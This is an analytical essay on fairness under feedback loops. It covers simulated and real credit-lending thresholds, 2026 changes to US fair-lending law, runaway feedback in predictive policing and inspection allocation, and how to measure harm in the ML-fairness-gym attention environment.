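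| Cumulative | Repaid loans and defaults over the whole run | How much credit and how much trouble did each group get? | When they got it, and whether the same few people got most of it |
| End-state | Distribution of scores in the last round | Where does the rule leave each group? | What people gained or lost on the way, and how the result would look at another stopping point |

The per-step true positive rate has a further weakness when lending decisions affect borrowers' later chances of repaying. It counts only those who would repay in the current round, and a default makes someone less likely to repay in the next. In the example, 27 members of group 2 default in round 1. If the bank had refused them instead, about 11 of them would have repaid a loan in round 2. After defaulting, only about five would. That leaves fewer applicants who would repay, and so fewer for the bank to wrongly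 refuse, which means the harm the bank did in round 1 makes its true positive rate in round 2 look better.

End-state averages have the opposite weakness, since they include everyone but blend them together. After two rounds of lending by the equal-opportunity bank, group 2's average is back at 54%. The average doesn't show that the share of the group with a score high enough for the profit-maximising bank has grown from 40% to 52%, while more than a third of the group has fallen to the lowest score.

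A useful report on a simulated lender would therefore contain at least:

- true positive rates for each round, with the number of people behind each one;
- repaid loans and defaults per member of each group, added up over the run;
- the whole distribution of scores at several stopping points;
- the same figures for a profit-maximising bank that starts from the same population.

If there is room for only one of these measures, the totals of repaid loans and defaults are probably the best choice. They show both greater access and the damage from overlending, and readers can decide how to weigh the two. But they don't show whether a group ends the run in a much weaker position than it began, so anyone making a decision about a real system also needs the end-state figures.

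The per-step rates are still worth reporting, because an auditor can use them each quarter to check whether the bank is following its own rule, without waiting years for the outcome. But they can't show that the rule is good for the people it covers.

### Separate thresholds on real credit data

Meursault and colleagues used anonymous American credit records from the credit bureau Equifax, covering 2000 to 2021, to test what would be lost by requiring equal true positive rates. The data did not include race, so they grouped people by neighbourhood income. An area counted as lower-income if its median income was under 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it was outside one. They predicted whether each person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years.

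If lenders used one profit-maximising threshold for everyone, 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas would get a loan, compared with 91% elsewhere. This is probably because credit scores predict repayment less accurately in lower-income areas, so more good borrowers there get poor scores.

The researchers then lowered the threshold for lower-income areas until the rates matched, and left the other group's threshold unchanged. The original method of Hardt and colleagues usually raises the other group's threshold a little, which would have reduced lending to that group. Closing the gap reduced profit by about 0.6%, where profit is a score that adds 1 for each repaid loan and subtracts 4 for each default.

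Better prediction can make up for that cost. The researchers compared logistic regression, long a standard method for credit scoring, with a newer method that combines many decision trees. A lender that moved from the older method with one threshold to the newer method with two would eliminate the gap of seven percentage points and raise its profit from just under 990 to just under 995, on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum. This is attractive for a lender that is about to replace its model anyway. However, the lender would earn even more by replacing the model and keeping one threshold, so equalizing the rates would still reduce profit.

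The effect on borrowers is less clear because the paper's figures can't all be right. The paper reports that in lower-income areas, the share of people who get a loan and repay it rises from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who get one and default rises from 2.3% to 4.1%. That would be more than five extra repayers for each extra defaulter. Since a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, this change would increase profit, but the paper finds a decrease. A rise in the true positive rate from 85% to 91% would imply a gain of about 4.5 points in repaid loans instead of 9.6, or two and a half extra repayers for each extra defaulter.

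On that estimate, about 71% of the extra borrowers repay. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed in their experiment, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The extra loans would then raise average scores slightly, so the conflict in the 2020 simulation might not arise here. This is a rough calculation, and the study covers only one round, so it doesn't show what happens to the scores of people who default or whether the lower threshold would need to move again.

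### What US law allows in late 2026

In the United States, whether a lender may use separate thresholds depends first on what defines the groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. The Fair Housing Act adds protections for home loans. Meursault and colleagues explain that lenders generally may not favour a protected class even if it has suffered discrimination in the past. In an ordinary loan program, a bank therefore can't give black applicants a lower threshold than white applicants to equalise true positive rates.

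The main exception used to be the special purpose credit program. A lender could take race or sex into account if it showed a need and wrote a plan stating whom the program would serve, by what standards and for how long. The mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, planned such programs for people in mostly black areas that had been redlined, where lenders had once refused to lend. In 2022, eight federal agencies encouraged lenders to consider these programs, and Meursault and colleagues suggested that group-specific thresholds could be used within them.

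Commercial lenders have since lost most of that option. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The agency received about 64,500 comments and said that most opposed the rule, according to *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The CFPB still issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, largely unchanged according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

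The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its web page on the regulation, describes three changes:

- The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a policy that has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer on statements that merely create a negative impression.
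- Creditors may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. Law firms' summaries describe this as a restriction on for-profit lenders.

The agencies also withdrew their earlier encouragement. On 17 June the CFPB rescinded a 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs (law firm Goodwin, *CFPB Rescinds 2020 Advisory Opinion on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, 2026). Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026) reported in August that seven agencies had rescinded the 2022 statement. The Federal Reserve, the eighth, withdrew it separately, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

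The legality of thresholds based on neighbourhood income, like those in the Philadelphia study, is less clear. Income level is not a banned characteristic, but lenders usually can't use location because it can be a close proxy for race. Meursault and colleagues left open whether their thresholds would be legal. The new rule reduces one risk, since a rejected applicant from a richer area would find it harder to bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act. It does not protect a lender that chose neighbourhoods to disguise choosing by race.

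The rule may not last. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court to stop the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. This is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

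State law can also push lenders in the opposite direction. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender there could face one claim if its single threshold produces unequal results without a good business reason, and another if it sets a separate threshold for each race to fix them. Looking for a more accurate score would be safer, because it can reduce the number of good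 applicants the lender turns away without using group membership in the decision, although in the Philadelphia study better prediction alone left a large gap.

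## Allocating attention when you only find what you look for

The lending simulations mostly show population feedback. Researchers study data feedback by fixing the true incident rate at every site and letting the agency learn only from what its inspectors find. Real incident rates may respond to inspections, but even when rates are fixed, an agency can badly misjudge them from its own records.

### The Oakland simulation

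In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used police data from Oakland, California, to raise this concern. In 2010, two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But rates of drug use were fairly even across Oakland, according to estimates based on a national health survey.

Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked the places that would get extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

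That figure involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the result back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so this run doesn't measure how strong the effect is in practice.

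Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum answers both points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The study used drug crime because health surveys measure it without relying on police data. The feedback would appear wherever drug users live, since extra patrols make even representative records unrepresentative.

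### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a model simple enough to run by hand. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district, and each ball stands for a past find there. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds an incident, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of past finds.

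Suppose that a patrol in either district finds an incident half the time, and that the urn starts with one ball for each. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of a patrol in A | Patrol goes to | Incident found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | No |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | B | Yes |
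| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A | Yes |

The urn now holds four balls for A and two for B, so the officer has a two-in-three chance of going to A, even though the districts are identical. Four patrols in A produced three finds, while the only patrol in B produced one. B had more finds per patrol, but each find adds a ball to the urn regardless of how many patrols it took.

If the rates are equal, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 30 balls for A and 10 for B, A's final share averages 75% and usually lies between about 60% and 90%. On average, the loop preserves the old imbalance however long patrolling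 continues.

The result is more extreme if the rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to incidents, which would give B about 52% of patrols, but B's share instead approaches 100%. The two colours grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money.

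This can take a very long time. If both districts start with the same large number of balls, B's total has to grow about 2,000-fold before B gets two-thirds of the patrols. An agency that discards old records reaches that point sooner, because each new find then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and ran the urn for 1,000 days on the Oakland data. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first should therefore have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged to 100%.

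The agency may not notice anything wrong, because with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, sending the officer to B every day is also the way to find the most incidents. The harm is that A gets no attention, and over time the records make it look as if A doesn't need any.

Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest, can create a similar loop without sophisticated software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, which simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Over that period, PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so another agency's loop may not run in the same direction as Oakland's.

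### Discounting finds from heavily watched districts

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by changing which finds add a ball to it. After a find, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball belongs to the other district. If A's balls make up 75% of the urn, a find in A adds a ball 25% of the time, and a find in B adds one 75% of the time.

Suppose both districts have a 10% rate and the officer makes 400 patrols at these shares. On average, 300 patrols in A produce 30 finds and 100 patrols in B produce 10. The officer keeps a quarter of the finds from A and three-quarters of those from B, which is 7.5 from each, so the new records show equal rates.

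This works at any split. If p is A's share of the balls and λ stands for each district's incident rate, the expected numbers of balls added per day are

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

Both contain p(1 − p), so the new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and the urn moves towards the true proportions.

The method throws away 25 of the 40 finds. An agency can keep them all by dividing each district's finds by its chance of a patrol, which gives 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 for A and 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 for B. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. But a single find in a district with a 1% chance of a patrol counts as 100, so the estimates can vary widely.

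The correction only filters the input data, so an agency can apply it to software it can't inspect. Ensign and colleagues tested this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. Patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter. Adding it left them still noisy but centred roughly on the correct split.

Both versions require every district to have a known, nonzero chance of being patrolled. A system that always sends officers to the ten highest-ranked districts breaks this condition, and no weighting can recover what happened in the other districts.

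### What reports from the public change

Residents also report incidents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn, giving them one weight and the officer's finds another. The table shows the results of their formula for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, assuming reports and finds both follow the true rates.

| Weight on public reports | Weight on finds | B's long-run share of patrols |
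|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 0% | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports reduce the distortion but can't remove it. Here, though, even a small weight on reports removes most of it. For the two Oakland districts, weighting reports and finds equally gives the first district about 60% of the patrols, when the correct share is 56.7%. If the agency also uses the correction, it should discount only the finds, since patrols don't determine which reports come in.

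For many crimes, most of the data comes from reports by the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. The urn's runaway behaviour is therefore probably a bigger danger for drug possession, tax evasion or kitchen hygiene, where often no victim knows to complain.

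Reports, however, are also biased. If two districts have equal incident rates but residents report 80% of incidents in one and 50% in the other, an agency that allocates patrols by reports will send 62% of them to the first. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hot spots regardless of their actual crime. Discounting incidents that patrols find doesn't help here, because the patrols did not cause the distortion, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when reports don't follow true rates. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern gives an agency a reason to look closer, but it does not show how many incidents went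 unreported.

### An equal chance of discovery

Ensign and colleagues assume that attention should be proportional to incidents. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2019), Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues instead propose that an incident should be equally likely to be discovered wherever it happens. Two people who commit the same crime in different districts would then run the same risk of arrest. This goal is close to equality of opportunity in lending.

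Formally, let vᵢ be the number of inspectors at site i and cᵢ the number of incidents there. The discovery probability is the average discovery rate:

fᵢ(vᵢ) = E[finds(vᵢ, cᵢ) / cᵢ]

An allocation is α-fair if no two sites differ in this probability by more than α. With α = 0 the probabilities must be equal, and with α = 1 there is no constraint.

What this requires depends on how inspectors find incidents. Elzayn and colleagues study two extremes. In the random model, inspectors can't tell who is breaking the rules, so they check people or premises at random. If a site has mᵢ premises and inspectors check vᵢ of them, the discovery probability is vᵢ/mᵢ. In the precision model, each inspector finds an incident as long as any remain, so the number found is the smaller of vᵢ and the number of incidents at the site, cᵢ.

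The two goals can lead to quite different allocations. Suppose two districts have 1,000 workplaces each, with safety violations at 300 in district 1 and 100 in district 2. The agency can make 200 inspections and has to choose workplaces at random within each district.

| Rule | Inspections in districts 1 and 2 | Discovery rates | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 and 0 | 20% and 0% | 60 |
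| Proportional to violations | 150 and 50 | 15% and 5% | 50 |
| Equal discovery | 100 and 100 | 10% and 10% | 40 |

The proportional rule finds ten more violations than equal discovery, which matters to people who work in district 1. But it makes offenders there three times as likely to be caught as offenders in district 2, and employers there who have done nothing wrong three times as likely to be inspected as their counterparts in district 2. Elzayn and colleagues' definition doesn't cover people who have done nothing wrong, but when checks are random, equal discovery also gives them the same chance of being inspected in either district.

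Under the precision model, this conflict disappears. The proportional rule's 150 and 50 inspectors would find 150 of 300 violations in one district and 50 of 100 in the other, or half in each. The goals conflict again if the counts vary from day to day. Suppose one site has two incidents every day, while another has one or three with equal probability, and each has two inspectors. The first site's discovery rate is always 100%. The second's is 100% on quiet days and 67% on busy ones, for an average of 83%, so it needs more inspectors to match the first site's rate even though both sites average two incidents.

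Real inspectors fall somewhere in between. Semsar and colleagues assume that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of noticing any given crime, so k officers detect it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Under that assumption, equal discovery requires the same number of officers in every neighbourhood, however much crime it has. An agency that adopts equal discovery without studying how its inspectors work could easily choose the wrong allocation.

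### What equal discovery costs

Elzayn and colleagues measure how much a fairness constraint reduces finds by dividing the most finds possible without the constraint by the most possible with it. In the workplace example, this ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, under exact equality. It can be much higher. If ten sites are the same size and every incident happens at one of them, random checks with equal discovery find only a tenth of what the greedy rule finds.

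The fairness constraint seemed to reduce finds only slightly on real crime counts. Elzayn and colleagues used the incidents reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016, which averaged about 564 a day, and assumed the precision model. With 400 officers, the constraint did not reduce finds if the agency tolerated a difference of four percentage points between districts. With 50 officers, a tolerance of ten points was enough to avoid any loss.

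The result for 50 officers offers limited reassurance because they can discover at most about 9% of 564 incidents, so a ten-point tolerance would allow some districts to get almost no attention. The result for 400 officers means more, but it still assumes that officers never miss and that reported crimes are all the crimes that occurred.

### Learning rates from truncated counts

An agency that wants equal discovery under the precision model has to know how incidents are distributed at each site, but its own counts are capped at the number of inspectors it sends. If five inspectors find three incidents, there were exactly three, but if they find five, there may have been more.

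Suppose two inspectors work at a site for ten days. They find nothing on one day, one incident on three days and two on six days. The plain average is 1.5 a day, which is too low, because some of those six days probably had more than two incidents. Elzayn and colleagues assume that daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a constant average rate λ. They then choose the λ that makes the observations most likely, using these probabilities for o finds by v inspectors:

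- if o is less than v, the Poisson probability of exactly o incidents, λᵒe^(−λ)/o!
- if o equals v, the probability of v or more incidents.

For the ten days in the example, the best estimate is about 2.1 incidents a day.

Elzayn and colleagues' algorithm starts by dividing inspectors equally among the sites. In each round it estimates λ for every site, calculates the α-fair allocation with which inspectors would find the most if those estimates were right, sends the inspectors and updates the estimates with what they find. If the new allocation would leave a site with no inspectors, it repeats the previous round's allocation, because a wrong estimate for an unwatched site would never be corrected. They prove that the allocation converges to the best α-fair allocation.

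The proof needs the assumption about the shape of the distribution. Without it, a site might occasionally have far more incidents than the inspectors sent there could ever have counted. Elzayn and colleagues show that any method that guarantees near-exact fairness must then send large numbers of inspectors to each site in turn, for many rounds. The Poisson assumption fitted the Philadelphia counts well. In a simulation with 500 officers, the allocation converged well before the end of the 2,000 rounds. The estimated rates were still too low in every district, but by such a consistent amount that the allocation was about right.

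### What an agency has to decide

The choice of rule depends on what the attention is for. If inspections mainly protect potential victims, there is a good case for allocating them in proportion to incidents. If they mainly lead to penalties, such as fines or arrests, equal discovery seems fairer. An agency may also decide to find as much as it can, but then it should not assume that incidents are distributed the way its finds are.

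Whatever the agency chooses, it should probably keep some checks random. Suppose the officer in the urn model picks a district by coin toss on 10% of days and otherwise draws a ball as before. Two districts with equal rates then end up with equal shares of patrols, even without discounting finds. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B ends up with about 68% of patrols instead of 100%. That is still well above the 52% that would be proportional to its rate, so the agency should also discount finds or estimate the rates from the random checks alone.

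Random checks provide unbiased data, but slowly. Fifty random visits to a district with a 10% rate give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a neglected district with a rate of 30%, but telling 10% from 11% with reasonable confidence takes about 7,500 random visits to each district.

Tax authorities face the same choice. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used US audit data to test ways of selecting returns for audit. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment substantially biased estimates of total underpayment, but choosing a small share at random greatly reduced the bias. They also propose a method that draws riskier returns more often but with known probabilities, and weights the results as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. This removes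 the bias but makes the estimates noisier.

Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong, which Henderson and colleagues count as a reason to do no more of them than necessary. An agency with poor records could start with a large random share and cut it as its estimates settle. It should always keep some random checks, because without them it would have no independent way to notice changes in a district it had stopped visiting.

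## Allocating attention when attention changes the incidents

Inspections often change what happens at a site as well as what the agency learns about it. A restaurant that expects an inspector cleans its kitchen, and one that hasn't seen an inspector for years may stop cleaning. D'Amour and colleagues built this effect into their attention environment. According to the ML-fairness-gym documentation, the environment generalises the models of Ensign and colleagues and of Elzayn and colleagues. The agency in this environment faces both population feedback and data feedback.

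### How the environment works

The agency has N units of attention, such as inspectors, to divide among K sites. Yu and colleagues restate a round as follows:

1. The agency sends a whole number of units, aₖ, to each site k.
2. The environment draws the number of incidents at the site, yₖ, from a Poisson distribution whose average is the site's incident rate, Rₖ.
3. The agency finds the smaller of aₖ and yₖ, as in Elzayn and colleagues' precision model.
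4. The rate changes for the next round. It falls to Rₖ − d·aₖ if the site received any units and rises to Rₖ + d if it received none.

The number d sets how strongly incidents respond to attention. With d = 0.1, a site with a rate of 4 drops to 3.7 if it gets three inspectors and rises to 4.1 if it gets none. With d = 0, every rate stays fixed. A rate can't fall below zero. The drop depends on how many inspectors come, not on what they find, so in this model their presence alone deters incidents.

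Yu and colleagues used six units, five sites and d = 0.1. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the starting incident rates for that version as 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.5. At these rates, an average round has 22.5 incidents, of which the six units can find at most about 27%. The agency gains 1 point for each incident it finds and loses 0.25 for each one it misses.

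The fairness measure compares cumulative discovery rates. If Fₖ is the number of incidents found at site k since the start and Yₖ the number that occurred there, the measure is the largest difference between any two sites in

Fₖ / (Yₖ + 1)

The added 1 avoids dividing by zero at a site that has had no incidents. A gap of 0 means the agency has found the same share of incidents at every site. A real agency would have to estimate Yₖ.

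### Why fixed rates can give the wrong ranking

In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) ran three rules in this environment, with fixed incident rates and with rates that responded to attention. The uniform rule ignores the incident rates. The greedy rule estimates them and sends inspectors where they are likely to find the most incidents. The constrained greedy rule does the same but limits how much the chance of discovery may differ between sites.

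Yu and colleagues report that the greedy rule found the most incidents in the 2020 study and was the fairest of the rules compared. This is surprising for a rule with no fairness constraint, and it is unlikely to hold when incident rates are fixed. The table shows how a greedy rule given the five starting rates would allocate six inspectors.

| Site's incident rate | Inspectors sent | Share of incidents found |
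|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

The third inspector at the busiest site has a 99% chance of finding something, while an inspector at the site with a rate of 3 has a 95% chance. Because of that small difference, the greedy rule sends no inspectors to the last two sites. If the rates never change, it never will, and the gap stays at about 37 percentage points. The agency could find about 25% of incidents at every site by moving inspectors around from round to round, though it would find roughly one fewer incident every three rounds. A well-informed rule with a tight fairness constraint would therefore produce more equal results than the greedy rule. A loose constraint might make no difference, however. Henzinger and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 75 points, which would not have changed the greedy allocation in the table.

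When the rates respond to inspection, with d = 0.1, the greedy allocation lowers the three highest rates and raises the two lowest by 0.1 each round. A greedy rule that always knows the current rates first sends an inspector to the fourth site in round five and to the fifth site in round eleven. By then the rates are 5.5, 4.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5, so the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 6.5 to 3.

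The greedy rule thus moves towards equal treatment, though it isn't designed to, because incidents rise at neglected sites until the rule allocates attention there. This probably explains the 2020 ranking that Yu and colleagues report. A fairness constraint has less to correct in this setting, and an agency that chose its rule by testing it on fixed rates could accept the drawbacks of a constraint it doesn't need. But this equality comes partly from letting incidents rise at the quieter sites. The fifth site's rate rose from 1.5 to 2.5 before anyone visited it.

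The greedy rule also does not account for prevention. If the agency instead sends two inspectors to the busiest site and one to each of the others in the opening round, it finds 5.7 incidents on average instead of 5.9, but the five rates fall by a total of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The agency finds about a quarter of an incident fewer in that round, and 0.2 fewer incidents occur in every later round. If preventing an incident is worth as much as finding one, the reduction makes up for this loss within two rounds. Under the reward that Yu and colleagues use, it takes about six.

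How long an agency must wait to see these effects depends on d. Henzinger and colleagues used d = 0.0025 in their runs with responding rates, so a neglected site's rate takes 40 rounds to rise by 0.1, compared with one round in Yu and colleagues' version. In a short trial, rates that respond as slowly as they do with d = 0.0025 would look much like fixed rates.

### The greedy rule with five sites and with ten

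Yu and colleagues tested the greedy rule against several rules learned by trial in the simulation. With six units and five sites, the greedy rule assigned all the attention to one site after another. The attended site improved while the rest got worse, so incident rates swung up and down. The average rate was much higher than under most of the learned rules. The greedy rule still had the smallest gap at the end of the run, although two learned rules that took fairness into account kept it low more consistently during the run.

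They then raised the number of sites to ten but kept six units. Under the greedy rule, the average incident rate rose uncontrollably and the rule's reward collapsed.

Yu and colleagues don't work out why in numbers, but the equation for the rates allows a simple calculation. Each unit takes d off the summed rate of all sites, and each site without a unit adds d. If m sites receive at least one unit, the summed rate changes in one round by

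d × (K − m − N)

The table gives the result for six units and d = 0.1.

| Sites that receive units | Change in summed rate, 5 sites | Change in summed rate, 10 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 | – | −0.2 |

With ten sites, putting all six units on one site lowers its rate by 0.6, but the rates at the other nine rise by a total of 0.9. Putting one unit on each of six sites also lowers their combined rate by 0.6, and the rates at the other four rise by a total of only 0.4. With five sites, even putting all six units on one site reduces the overall total, because that site's rate falls by 0.6 and the other four rise by a combined 0.4.

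These figures hold only while the rates are far enough above zero. If all six inspectors go to a site whose rate is 0.2, that rate can fall by only 0.2 while the other four gain 0.4, so the total rises. This is why sending all the inspectors to one site after another doesn't drive all five rates to zero.

The sum depends only on how many sites get no inspectors, not on how the agency divides its inspectors among the sites it visits. The first inspector sent to a neglected site turns a rise of 0.1 into a fall of 0.1, a difference of 0.2, while each further inspector there lowers the rate by only another 0.1. This relies on the strong assumption that one inspector is enough to stop a site of any size from getting worse. If a large site needed several, spreading inspectors thinly would work less well.

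The formula also shows how many sites it takes for the collapse to begin. Under full concentration, the summed rate holds steady at seven sites and rises at eight or more. With one unit on each of six sites, it holds steady at twelve. From eight to eleven sites, therefore, the choice of rule can decide whether incidents rise or fall. With more than twelve, the total rises however the agency allocates its six units.

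Yu and colleagues explain the difficulty differently, noting that an agency with fewer units than sites can't lower every rate in the same round. (With K sites and N units, they print the condition for driving all rates to zero as K ≥ N, which looks reversed, since lowering every rate in the same round takes at least one unit per site.) But the agency can still lower every rate over time. If it has six units for ten sites and rotates them evenly, each site gets a unit in six rounds out of ten. Its rate falls by a total of 0.6 in those rounds and rises by 0.4 in the other four, for a net fall of 0.2 every ten rounds.

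If two sites both have a rate of 3 and only one has an inspector, a second inspector has a 95% chance of finding an incident at the site without one and an 80% chance at the other. Once the rates were similar, a greedy rule that knew the true rates would therefore spread its six inspectors over six sites, and the total would fall.

So the collapse probably comes from bad estimates more than from greed. The greedy rule has to estimate the rates from counts that can't exceed the number of inspectors it sent. A rule that used these counts uncorrected would rank the crowded site as the busiest and send everyone back there, while the empty sites got worse without producing any data. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a modeller could do so by giving the greedy rule the true rates. If the rule then coped with ten sites, the agency should work on better estimates before replacing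 the rule.

Either way, the result with five sites did not indicate what would happen with ten, even though only the number of sites changed. The ML-fairness-gym documentation cautions that a policy with good outcomes under some settings may have very different outcomes under others.

### A small gap can hide rising harm

Even after the collapse, the greedy rule was fairer than two of the learned rules by Yu and colleagues' measure. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten sites each start with a rate of 10, d is 0.1, and the agency has six inspectors. One rule sends all six to the same site each round, and the other sends them to six different sites. Both rules rotate through the ten sites. The table shows approximate results after 1,000 rounds.

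| | All six at one site | One at each of six sites |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate at each site | 40 | Near 0 |
| Incidents at each site over the run | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of incidents found | 2.4% | 11% |
| Gap in discovery rates between sites | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Both rules treat the sites equally and score the same on the fairness measure. But under one of them, each site has ten times as many incidents as under the other, and its incident rate has quadrupled and is still rising.

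The gap cannot be larger than the highest discovery rate at any site. If incidents at every site far exceed what inspectors can discover, every discovery rate falls towards zero, and so does the gap. A rule can therefore look fair because it is failing, which may be why the greedy rule still did fairly well on this measure with ten sites.

Conversely, a rule that succeeds in preventing incidents can preserve a gap in discovery rates. Suppose two sites have each had 100 incidents, and the agency found 30 at the first and 10 at the second. If it then prevents all further incidents at both, the gap stays at about 20 percentage points. An agency that let incidents continue could close the gap by finding more of them at the second site.

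Xu and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind account for the ratio of finds to incidents but not the number of incidents, which may also need a limit. They suggest adding a term for that number to the objective.

### Choosing a measure of harm

The reward counts every find as a gain, so it can't serve as that measure. At the five starting rates, the greedy rule finds about 5.9 incidents per round and misses about 16.6, which gives it a reward of roughly 1.8, while an agency that had prevented every incident would receive zero. In Yu and colleagues' results with five sites, one of the learned rules soon pushed the incident rates to zero. They report that it performed badly for that reason, so ranking the rules by reward alone would penalize this one for eliminating incidents.

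In a harder version of the environment, Xu and colleagues drop the points for finds and penalise only missed incidents, so preventing every incident gives the best possible score. But a found incident still carries no penalty, which is reasonable only if finding it stops the damage, as when an inspector finds a faulty brake before anyone drives the lorry. Recording an injury does not prevent it, so an agency that deals with injuries should count all incidents, found or missed.

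A report on an allocation rule therefore needs at least these figures for each site, at several points in the run:

- the number of incidents that occurred;
- the number that the agency missed;
- the share that it found, with the largest gap between sites.

Each site also needs its own figure because the total can fall while the rate at one site rises. If the greedy rule starts with the allocation in the earlier table, the total falls by 0.4 in the first round even though two of the five sites get worse.

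Reducing harm and equalising discovery can also conflict when some sites respond to attention more than others. In Xu and colleagues' harder version, 30 inspectors cover five sites with starting rates of 30, 25, 22.5, 17.5 and 12.5. Each inspector lowers the rate by 0.004 at the busiest site and by 0.04 at the quietest. If a site is neglected, its rate rises each round, by 0.08 at the busiest site and by 2 at the quietest.

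If the agency sends 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 of its 30 inspectors to the five sites in the opening round, from the busiest site to the quietest, it finds between about 27% and 32% of incidents at each, and the summed rate falls by 0.46. If it instead sends one inspector to each of the four busiest sites and 26 to the quietest, the summed rate falls by 1.09. But it then finds nearly everything at the quietest site and only 3% at the busiest, and its total finds drop from about 30 to between 16 and 17. To decide sensibly how much prevention to give up for equal discovery, the agency needs an estimate of how each site responds.

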